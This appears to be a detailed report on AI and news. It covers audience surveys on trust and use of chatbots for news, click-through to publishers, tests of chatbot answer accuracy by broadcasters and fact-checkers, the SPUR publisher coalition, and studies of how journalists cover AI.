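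People are more comfortable with journalists using AI behind the scenes. In 2025, 55% were comfortable with journalists using it to correct spelling and grammar, and 53% with translation. Only 30% were comfortable with AI rewriting an article for different readers, 26% with it creating a realistic image where no photograph exists, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author. British journalists' use of AI in 2024 fitted these preferences quite well, as many more used it for transcription and grammar than for making images, audio or video.

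The survey also asked whether news produced mostly by AI, with some human oversight, would be better or worse than news produced by a journalist. The share who expected it to be cheaper to make exceeded the share who expected the opposite by 39 percentage points. People also tended to expect it to be more up to date (by 22 points) but less trustworthy (by 19 points). Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher conclude that people think the benefits will go mainly to publishers. That would explain why comfort has not risen with use. Someone who saves time with a chatbot benefits directly, but a reader gains little from a newspaper's lower costs unless the newspaper spends the savings on better journalism.

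Comfort with news made entirely by humans appears to have risen from 62% to 67%, but part of the rise may come from adding Australia, Finland and Norway to the survey. If the 2026 figure is an average of all nine countries, and opinion in the original six did not change, the three new countries would have to average 77%. That is high but possible, since the gap between comfort with human-made and AI-made news was especially wide in neighbouring Denmark. Comfort with news made by AI with human oversight fell from 21% to 19%, a change too small to be meaningful.

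The 12% is also a poor forecast of what people will use. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the news reads text written entirely by AI, though usually based on journalists' reporting. In 2026, 72% of those who used AI for news said they trusted the answers. Respondents who hear "news made entirely by AI" may think of a newspaper without journalists, such as Redazione Zero in Italy, rather than a quick question to ChatGPT. Abu-Fadel adds that discomfort in the 2026 survey was especially high for commentary and opinion, which people presumably read to learn what a particular person thinks.

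In 2025, most people had little direct experience of AI in news. Sixty percent did not regularly see AI features such as summaries or chatbots on news sites. Although 77% used the news daily, only 19% saw labels disclosing the use of AI that often. About 15% said they often or always came across stories they suspected, perhaps wrongly, were made with AI but not labelled. Forty-three percent expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets would use AI, and 28% expected small ones, so an outlet with a good reputation may not be blamed for the mistakes of a bad one.

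### What people use chatbots for

In 45 markets, the Digital News Report asked people who get news from chatbots what they use them for. They could choose more than one answer:

| Use | Share of chatbot news users |
|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 42% |
| Getting the latest news | 35% |
| Summarising news | 34% |
| Judging how reliable a source is | 33% |
| Making news easier to understand | 30% |

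Four of these five uses involve doing something with a story, and the fifth is simply getting the news. A newspaper can write more clearly and publish summaries, but it can't answer every reader's follow-up questions. The Institute suggests that publishers anticipate such questions in explainers and newsletters, and warns them against copying general chatbot features, where technology companies are likely to outpace them. This advice supports Chris Moran's reluctance to build a chatbot for Guardian readers, although his main objections concerned accuracy and accountability.

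Getting the latest news was the most common answer in the 2025 six-country survey, at 54%. The countries and answer options differ between surveys, so the results don't show that people have since moved from getting headlines to asking questions. In 2025, 48% of news users aged 18 to 24 had asked AI to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over.

The rankings also vary by country. Summarising comes first in the United Kingdom and Canada, and getting the latest news comes first in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators. If 4% of about 2,000 British respondents use chatbots for news, the British ranking is based on about 80 people at most. Even in a random sample of that size, a percentage could be off by 11 points.

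Asking a chatbot to judge a source ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have little press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People who distrust their local media have good reason to want an outside opinion. A survey of users can't measure whether chatbots are accurate enough to give them a sound one.

When the Institute asked people why they used chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said chatbots were faster than other sources. Respondents also wanted help with complicated stories (36%), a way to combine reports from several outlets (35%), and news translated into their own language (33%). Only 24% said a chatbot was the first place they went for most things. This suggests that people turn to chatbots for particular tasks that ordinary news sites do less well.

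### Trust in chatbots

Across the 48 markets, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. In Britain, 6% of people trust chatbot answers, the lowest share in any of the markets.

The Institute's "users" are probably people who get news from a chatbot rather than everyone who uses one, though its wording leaves this slightly unclear. If *u* is the share of users, then 44*u* + 17(1 − *u*) should equal 20, which gives *u* = 3/27, or about 11%. That is close to the 10% who use chatbots for news and well below any plausible figure for all chatbot users.

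By the same arithmetic, more than three quarters of the people who trust chatbot news don't use it. Out of 1,000 people, about 100 use chatbots for news, and 44 of them trust what they get. Of the other 900, about 153 trust chatbot news. Trust is therefore not enough to make someone a user, and it isn't necessary either, since 56% of users don't express trust.

Many of the 83% of non-users who do not express trust may be undecided rather than distrustful. As Simon points out, many people have no firm view of whether AI's output is reliable. Respondents who have never asked a chatbot about the news have little basis for one.

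Measured trust among users also depends on the question asked. The Digital News Report found that 44% trusted AI chatbots for news, while the later nine-country survey found 72%. A few months of software improvements can't explain such a large difference. The surveys covered different countries, but their wording probably matters more. People may be wary of "news from AI chatbots" in general but satisfied with the answers they personally received. They are also likely to remember an answer as good if they never discovered a mistake in it.

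### Why the link between trust and use doesn't show a cause

In markets where more people trust chatbot news, more people also use it. A chart reproduced in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives an R² of 0.81 across 48 markets, meaning that a straight line through the points accounts for 81% of the variation in use. The link is much weaker for social media, where people often see news without looking for it.

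The Institute's explanation is that people choose deliberately to get news from a chatbot, so trust plays an important role in that choice. That is reasonable, but the figures would look the same if people came to trust chatbots by using them. If 200 people out of 1,000 trust chatbots from the start, and 22% of those 200 and 7% of the other 800 begin using them for news, there will be 100 users, 44 of whom trust chatbots. If instead only 170 trust chatbots at the start, and trust has no effect on who begins using them, 17 of 100 new users will already trust them. If good experiences then win over another 27, the total is again 44. In both cases, 17% of the remaining 900 people trust chatbots.

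Other factors could raise both trust and use. People who are enthusiastic about new technology may be quick to try chatbots and to believe them. National press coverage of AI could have a similar effect on a whole country. People in some countries may also be more inclined to answer any survey question positively, which would raise both reported trust and reported use and strengthen the correlation across markets.

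The reasons users give for using AI suggest that trust is not the main one. In the 2026 nine-country survey, 64% said they used AI because it gave faster or easier answers and 56% because they could interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Still, convenience may attract only people who already consider chatbots reliable enough. Establishing whether trust or use came first would take a study over time or an experiment, as it would with journalists' complaints about routine work.

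### How many people click through to the source

In the Digital News Report, 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. This figure is widely misread because it includes people who don't use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents in those markets do, so roughly four in ten of these users (4/9, or 44%) say they always or often click through.

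Because both numbers are rounded, the true result could be somewhat different. The 4% could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5%, and the 9% anything from 8.5% to 9.5%, so the share of users lies between 37% and 53%. The Institute gives the exact figure elsewhere in the same edition, and it is 42%:

| Where people find news | Always or often click through, share of all respondents | Share of those who use it for news |
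|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

Chatbots look like a poor source of traffic for publishers when clicking through is measured among all respondents, but about as good as search engines when it is measured among users. The share of all respondents is closer to what a publisher needs to know about its total audience, because a small group of willing clickers can't produce much traffic. Even if every chatbot user in the 27 markets clicked through regularly, they would make up only 9% of respondents, less than half the 19% who already do so from search. The share of users is better for judging whether chatbots discourage clicking, although chatbot users are unusually keen on news and might click more than other people whatever they used.

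Some journalists missed the distinction. PPC Land's *news sites are dying social media and chatbots are eating the audience* says that the Institute surveyed chatbot users and that only 4% of them click through, which understates the true share by a factor of ten. The summary at the top of The Decoder's article places the 4% directly after a figure for "active users", though the body correctly refers to all respondents. GIJN and Press Gazette's *news publishing trends for 2026* both used the 42% figure. The Institute reasonably used the 4% in its charts to compare platforms with very different numbers of users, but a reader who sees only the chart can easily misread the figure.

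The share of chatbot news users who report clicking through ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. In Britain, 4% of all respondents use chatbots for news and 1% click through regularly. These figures are too imprecise to give a reliable rate for British users, since rounding alone would allow anything from about 11% to 43%.

People who click through from chatbots most often want more detail (51%), though this reason is more common among people who click from search (59%) or social media (60%). Chatbot users are more likely than either group to want to verify the story (44%) or find out about its source (43%). Publishers might therefore gain more from chatbot links if their pages quickly show who reported the story and how they know it.

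### Clicking on AI search answers

Many more people see AI answers in search engines than ask a chatbot about the news. In the 2025 six-country survey, 54% had seen an AI answer to one of their searches in the past week. The share was 70% in Argentina but 29% in France, where Google had not yet introduced its summaries. In 2026, the overall share was 57% across nine countries.

Of those who had seen AI answers in 2025, 33% said they always or often clicked the links in them, 37% sometimes did, and 28% rarely or never did. Those who always or often clicked made up about 18% of all respondents. Another 19% of respondents did not know whether they had seen an AI answer, so some people must be reading them without noticing and can't report whether they click.

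Half of those who had seen AI answers trusted them, and those who trusted them were more likely to click through regularly (46%) than those who distrusted them (20%). If people clicked mainly to check doubtful answers, one would expect those who distrusted the answers to click more. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher suggest that people use the links to read further, but also note that clicking could create trust, because people may find that the answer matches the source. Several respondents said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere. A person who distrusts an AI answer may ignore it and scroll down to the ordinary results.

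### Reported clicks and measured traffic

All these figures are self-reported. Most people don't remember how often they clicked a link last week, and some may want to seem careful about checking their sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece for Press Gazette, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is much lower than the 42% among news users but doesn't contradict it, because it covers ChatGPT users in general, many of whom use it for recipes or emails.

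Even if respondents answered honestly and accurately, the 42% is a share of people, and the share of answers that lead to a visit could be lower. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 42 ask five questions a week and click after 60% of the answers. The other 58 ask 20 questions a week and click after 5%. Together they ask 1,370 questions and click 184 times, so only about 13% of answers produce a visit. This difference matters to publishers because they earn money from visits, and the heaviest users may click least.

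In data from Chartbeat, an analytics company that measures visits directly, traffic from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. That is about twice the yearly decline that the executives' forecast implies for the next three years. As recently as October 2025, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher wrote that Chartbeat's data suggested the feared effect had not yet reached the industry as a whole.

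The survey answers had shown little sign of such a fall. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who said search was their main gateway to news did not change among older respondents and fell by three percentage points among those under 35. Both results can be right, since people may search as often as before but click less because the answer is already on the page. The lost visits may also have gone largely to articles about health, travel or television, since Google mostly leaves its AI summaries out of searches for breaking news. Respondents who cut their visits by a third could still truthfully call search their main gateway.

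AI is probably responsible for part of the decline in traffic, but Chartbeat's comparison can't show how much. Interest in news was unusually high in November 2024 because of the American presidential election, so some of the fall would have happened anyway, particularly in the United States. Google also changes its rankings for reasons unrelated to AI. Reach, a British newspaper publisher, told investors in March 2026 that its traffic from Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles, had dropped by 46% in the second half of 2025. Reach's chief executive blamed Google's preference for video and posts by ordinary users.

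In the 2026 nine-country survey, people who use AI for information said they now use both search engines and news less, with a larger reduction for search. Nielsen takes this as a sign that AI threatens Google and other established platforms too. A publisher that relies on search could lose visits both when Google answers the question itself and when readers stop asking Google.

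## Tests of what chatbots say about the news

In July 2026, six popular chatbots corrected false stories from foreign states about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Tests of this kind measure the quality of answers independently of users' opinions. Testers put a fixed set of questions to several chatbots on set dates and save the answers. Journalists or researchers then score the answers, usually on whether the facts are right, the cited sources support them and the reader gets enough context.

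### Tests from 2026

NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, tested six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude). They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and asked every chatbot two questions about each one, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false. Roughly 45 of the 180 answers in the full test fell short.

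NPR also ran the questions through four search engines, which few testers do. For this comparison, a chatbot failed only if it never challenged the false story, and a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Both standards were lenient, since a page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass, as would a chatbot that expressed doubt only at the end of its answer.

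The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, while Bing's failed to correct most of them. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Most of those unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

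Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use. That is fair, because a chatbot could handle Russian propaganda well and still get a council tax deadline wrong. Google also said some of the answers had since been updated, and Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft. Repeating the same 30 questions now would therefore partly measure those changes.

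Full Fact ran a test closer to everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods on the more sensitive subjects. But some gave old figures or policies as current, several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

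Asking the same question every day can catch errors that come and go. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 90% of days, a test on a single day has a one in ten chance of finding the error. Over 70 days, the chatbot would be wrong about seven times, which is enough for a tester to notice.

### The broadcasters' study

The most detailed evidence on ordinary news questions is EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. They published it in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, in 14 languages:

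- English: BBC, CBC (Canada), Deutsche Welle (Germany) and NPR.
- German: ARD, ZDF and SRF (Switzerland).
- French: Radio France, RTBF (Belgium) and Radio-Canada.
- Dutch: NOS/NPO and VRT (Belgium).
- Other languages: Czech Radio, Yle (Finnish and Swedish), GPB (Georgian), Rai (Italian), LRT (Lithuanian), NRK (Norwegian), RTP (Portuguese), RTVE (Spanish), SVT (Swedish) and Suspilne (Ukrainian).

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real searches, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

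They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and were significant in 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%.

The EBU published the number of ratings for each assistant, which makes it possible to separate factual errors from the rest:

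| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual errors | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the fewest significant factual errors. When the EBU also counted misquotations, all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Gemini's sourcing problems considerably raised the overall rate of significant problems, which was only about 34% for the other three assistants together. Readers who just wanted the right answer would have had little reason to avoid Gemini, but readers who wanted to check the answer and publishers who wanted credit for their reporting would have had good reason to.

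When asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity included an invented statement from the city council in a list of "Key Quotes". Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation.

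The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could well be chance.

Two changes between the rounds make the comparison less certain. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants the first time and free versions the second time, which may hide some of the improvement. But the broadcasters also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer questions were about developing stories, which are hard for assistants. That would exaggerate the improvement.

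### How questions and scoring change the result

The broadcasters' results varied widely with the question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same assistants could therefore have a reported failure rate of about 10% or nearly 50%, depending on the questions a tester chose. Assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines, detailed figures, and subjects where readers need to know whose opinion they are reading.

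NewsGuard's regular audits, which test chatbots on false claims that are currently spreading, show the same thing over time. The failure rate fell from 40% in June to 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The chatbots are very unlikely to have improved that much in a month. June had more breaking news, and NewsGuard (2025) found that reliable reports on it were often scarce or late. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Because the results vary so much from month to month, that figure alone is not evidence of progress or decline.

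The language of a question can also affect the answer. NPR asked in English how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, and ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik and repeated the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. These were different chatbots, so language may not explain the difference. But NPR also cites a study in Nature in which the same models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

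Scoring rules make almost as much difference as the questions. Counting minor problems raises the share of faulty answers in the broadcasters' study from 45% to 81%. Testers also have to decide how to score an answer that is partly right. NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, but added six paragraphs down that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a correction, which seems right because many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

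The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own journalism where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Many of them also normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. The assistants therefore had better access to reliable reporting than usual, so ordinary users may have received worse answers.

### The Institute's tests in 2024, and the end of refusals

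Refusals were a much bigger problem in 2024 than they are now. For *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the British general election in the two weeks before the vote on 4 July, and collected 300 responses. ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered, but Gemini often declined to.

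Some of the answers were out of date. One gave £7,500 as the threshold above which political parties must declare a donation, which had risen to £11,180 the previous November. The researchers also asked about claims that fact-checkers had examined, such as Labour's statement that its plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy. Full Fact had found that the figure was old and came from a report that did not assess Labour's plans. This was one of two questions that drew a false or misleading answer, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*.

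In its other test that year, the Institute asked ChatGPT and Bard (since renamed Gemini) for the top headlines from news sites in ten countries. ChatGPT replied in just over half of cases that it could not help, and Bard did so in about 95%. ChatGPT gave one of the site's current top stories in response to only about a tenth of requests.

Those limits have largely gone. All the chatbots in NPR's test could search the web, and the assistants in the broadcasters' study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. But fewer refusals also mean more chances to be wrong. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. Over the same period, the share of refusals fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses must have corrected the claim:

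| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

So the chatbots gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Among the questions they answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, which is worse but much less than a doubling. NewsGuard also counts refusals as failures in its overall failure rate, which gives developers an incentive to build chatbots that guess. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in other tests of language models.

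### What the tests leave out

An obvious objection to the study is that the broadcasters were judging how other companies' products used their own journalism. They also have an interest in the result, since the EBU is pressing regulators to act and wants public broadcasters' work to be easier to find in AI assistants. Hiding the assistants' names prevented journalists from favouring one company, but they could still have been strict with all of them.

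As a safeguard, each broadcaster's project team checked every significant problem that its journalists had reported, which should have removed many unfair ratings. The teams did not do the same check for errors that the journalists overlooked, so the study may have missed some. NPR took part in this study and published a fairly favourable result for chatbots the following year, which suggests that at least one broadcaster was willing to report good news about them. Outside researchers could settle much of the doubt by rescoring a few hundred of the answers.

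The age of the results is a bigger problem. By the time the study appeared, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The 45% describes free products from the middle of 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the error rate of today's chatbots. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would be valuable, particularly if it kept some questions and replaced others, since developers can fix the answers to questions they have seen.

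Few tests compare chatbots with the alternatives. The broadcasters' journalists did not rate any articles written by people, so the study cannot show how much worse the assistants were. The assistants' 45% rate of significant problems would look much worse if the same journalists had found such problems in 5% of ordinary news articles than if they had found them in 30%. Researchers could easily test this by mixing some unlabelled human-written summaries in with the assistants' answers.

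Researchers have also measured what people learn from chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Their belief in true statements rose and their belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the result held for all four issues, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive.

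This result is compatible with the broadcasters' findings. Journalists count a missing link or a slightly altered quotation as a significant problem, but it may not affect whether a reader learns that a policy exists. People may also get accurate information about long-running political issues but wrong answers about yesterday's earthquake. For most users, the beliefs they form matter more than the quality of the citations. Publishers have good reason to care about the citations too, because 42% of British adults told BBC researchers they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

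### The SPUR coalition

At the March 2026 conference, Chris Moran described one way publishers were responding, a coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR). It had started a few weeks earlier with the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph as members. *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that they first came together because AI companies were copying their content without a licence. Moran said the coalition was concerned with whether AI products present journalism accurately and cite it, and whether there is a business model for publishers. He conceded that these questions "might be impossible to answer".

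SPUR wants publishers to be able to control and monitor how AI systems use their work, and to be paid fairly if they choose to license it, according to SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions*. Its main product so far is a technical standard, released in early October 2026. Through the standard, SPUR asks AI companies to record when their systems retrieve a news article, cite it, or use it as evidence or reference (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*).

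Suppose a chatbot reads five articles to answer a question, cites two of them, and the user clicks on neither. The publishers earn nothing from visits and may not know that their reporting was used. With records of this kind, all five could see that the chatbot had retrieved their articles, and two could see that it had cited them. They could then negotiate a price for each use instead of depending on clicks.

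The coalition had 36 members after a news industry congress in Marseille. By 12 October, when the New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist joined, it had more than 80 in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). The owner of the Daily Mail joined the board in November, according to Owen's *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (2026).

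SPUR has made less visible progress with the AI companies, whose cooperation it needs because they hold the records. In early October it was still inviting large technology firms to join an advisory board. These firms have a practical reason to hesitate. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, notes that a company can quickly get publishers' material using free credits from web-scraping services, while negotiating permission takes much longer.

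Sweeting (2026) argues in *Controlling the Machines* that copyright industries have relied too much on lawsuits and too little on controlling the technology itself. His exception is the DVD, because film studios controlled the licence for its copy protection and manufacturers had to accept their terms to make players that could show Hollywood films. News publishers are in a weaker position because any program that can load a web page can usually read the article on it. They would need effective blocks, court victories or new laws to make licensing hard to avoid.

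SPUR's members can also make their own agreements, as the Guardian has with OpenAI. An AI company that already has deals with several large publishers has less need to negotiate with the rest, so smaller members probably depend most on the coalition staying united.

Even if every AI company adopted the standard, it would address only part of what Moran described. Someone could use the records to check that a chatbot had retrieved the right article, but not whether it had quoted the article correctly. In the broadcasters' study, Perplexity linked to a genuine BBC report on the Birmingham strike but altered a union leader's words, which someone could notice only by comparing the answer with the article.

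## How journalists cover AI, and what the conference said about its effects on society

For the first panel of the 2026 conference, the organisers asked which angles dominate news coverage of AI and whether journalists ask enough about power, labour and the climate, according to Pulitzer Center's *The AI Stories We Tell—and the Ones We Don't* (2026). The three speakers thought reporters too often repeat the technology companies' own account of AI. They based this on impressions from their work rather than counts of articles. Their agreement isn't surprising, since two of them have ties to the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports reporting on AI and accountability. Researchers who have coded large samples of articles largely confirm what the panel said about sources, but they also find more criticism of AI than the panel suggested.

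### The panel's criticisms and remedies

Geere reports in *AI*, a column for InPublishing magazine, that Niamh McIntyre said journalists sometimes write about AI in an "almost magical way". She argued that this intimidates reporters who don't specialise in technology and helps the companies that make AI. Joanna Kao agreed that many stories make AI seem scary and complicated, which discourages people from asking how it works.

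If Kao is right, a frightening article can be as useful to a company as a flattering one. A report that a new model could wipe out humanity is negative in tone, but it also presents the model as extraordinarily powerful. Counting negative articles therefore only partly tests the panel's criticism.

Kao also complained that journalists write about "AI" without saying which kind they mean. The term covers chatbots, face recognition and software that predicts hospital admissions, among other things. If a minister promises that AI will cut waiting lists, nobody can check the promise without knowing which kind of software the minister means.

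Technology companies had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2030 and to run their data centres on renewable energy. Akshat Rathi, who covers climate change, warned that they have since stepped back from these commitments, in some cases reversing them, and turned to AI. Rathi also called it a "red flag" that a lot of AI coverage cites no experts.

The speakers mostly recommended ordinary reporting methods. McIntyre finds sources among the lowest-paid workers, such as those who label data or moderate content, because other reporters often forget them and they may be more willing to talk than better-paid colleagues. These workers can describe what goes into a system and how the company treats them, though they will rarely know how well the finished product works. Kao recommended working with academics, since AI companies disclose little about themselves, and checking later whether announced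 claims came true. Rathi said Bloomberg's climate coverage had improved because the climate desk works with other desks as well as producing its own stories.

Kao's suggestion about announcements is probably the easiest to adopt, because a reporter only has to write down the claim and the date. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, also thinks outlets rarely go back to check whether AI products worked as described, according to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Neither Kao nor Porto gave a figure for how often outlets do this.

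### Whose voices appear in the coverage

The Institute's research on this question goes back to 2018, when Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The summary says a third of articles relied on industry sources, but the Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* says a third of all sources were from industry. The second version fits better with the Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which reports that 17% of sources were academics. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

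A newer study shows how closely sources and tone go together. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The papers published them between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Three graduate students coded whether each article emphasised AI's benefits or its costs, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product under discussion:

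| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A quarter of the articles relied entirely on sources with a stake in the subject. Of the 208 articles, 134 cited experts who did not work for a company, and the other 36% cited none. The 36% figure understates the problem Rathi raised, because some of the university researchers were describing systems they had built.

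An article's subject may determine both its sources and its tone, so the table doesn't prove that quoting a developer makes an article favourable. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, and one covering a wrongful arrest will call the defence lawyer. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

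Executives still seem to dominate coverage of AI. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), a report by Carma, which sells media analysis to companies, covers 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 outlets and 37 markets. It found that chief executives made up almost half of all commentators on AI and generated the most positive coverage. This share can't be compared directly with the third of British sources in 2018, since Carma may not count every person quoted as a commentator. But research in a 2026 special issue on AI hype also found that reporters relied on executives. According to a summary of the issue's introduction, *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026), reporters on automation used to rely mainly on government officials, and turned to technology executives once they began to call the subject AI.

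### How critical the coverage is

Few of the 208 American articles made grandiose claims about AI. More described it as falling short of earlier promises, and just over half mentioned its technical shortcomings. Benefits were emphasised in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%, but the Wall Street Journal, the most favourable of the three papers, published nearly half the articles. If each paper counted equally, the shares would be 42% and 40%.

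Later North American coverage was more often negative than positive. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two LLMs rate how each article portrayed AI and state the moral of the story. In North America, 33% of the ratings were negative and, going by the published regression, about 25% were positive. In the other three regions, 13% to 15% were negative and more than half were positive.

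Piper and Pearman attribute most of this difference to the general negativity of North American news. Articles there were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but only 5 points more likely after adjustment for sentiment. The adjustment may remove too much, because the published prompts asked the models how the story portrayed AI, not how negative the story was overall. An article expressing concern about AI would therefore get a negative rating for that concern, and adjusting for the rating would remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure. The 15-point gap is also closer to what readers encounter, whatever its cause.

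Coverage of AI in business is more positive. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, coded the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. Coverage in national news media was 38% positive and 34% negative, while coverage in the trade press was 54% positive and 11% negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found that most were neutral.

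| Study | What was rated | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 US articles, 2021–22 | 46% | 37% |
| Piper and Pearman | 2,832 North American articles, 2022–24 | about 25% | 33% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines, 2024–25 | 18% | 5% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 Danish headlines on companies, 2025 | 47% | 21% |

These figures don't show a trend, because the studies cover different countries and subjects. Rating only headlines also misses criticism in the articles. "OpenAI releases new model" is neutral, even if ten paragraphs of the article below it are about the model's faults. The two studies that rated whole articles found much more criticism, though one ends before ChatGPT's release and the other in 2024.

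Articles that criticize AI can still accept the companies' main assumption, that its impact is unavoidable. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less hype than critics of journalism often assume, but all three papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of Big Tech and that the papers should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing AI. For example, a newspaper could report every flaw in a school's new AI tutor without asking whether the school needed one. McIntyre and Kao objected to something similar, which can't be detected by counting positive and negative articles.

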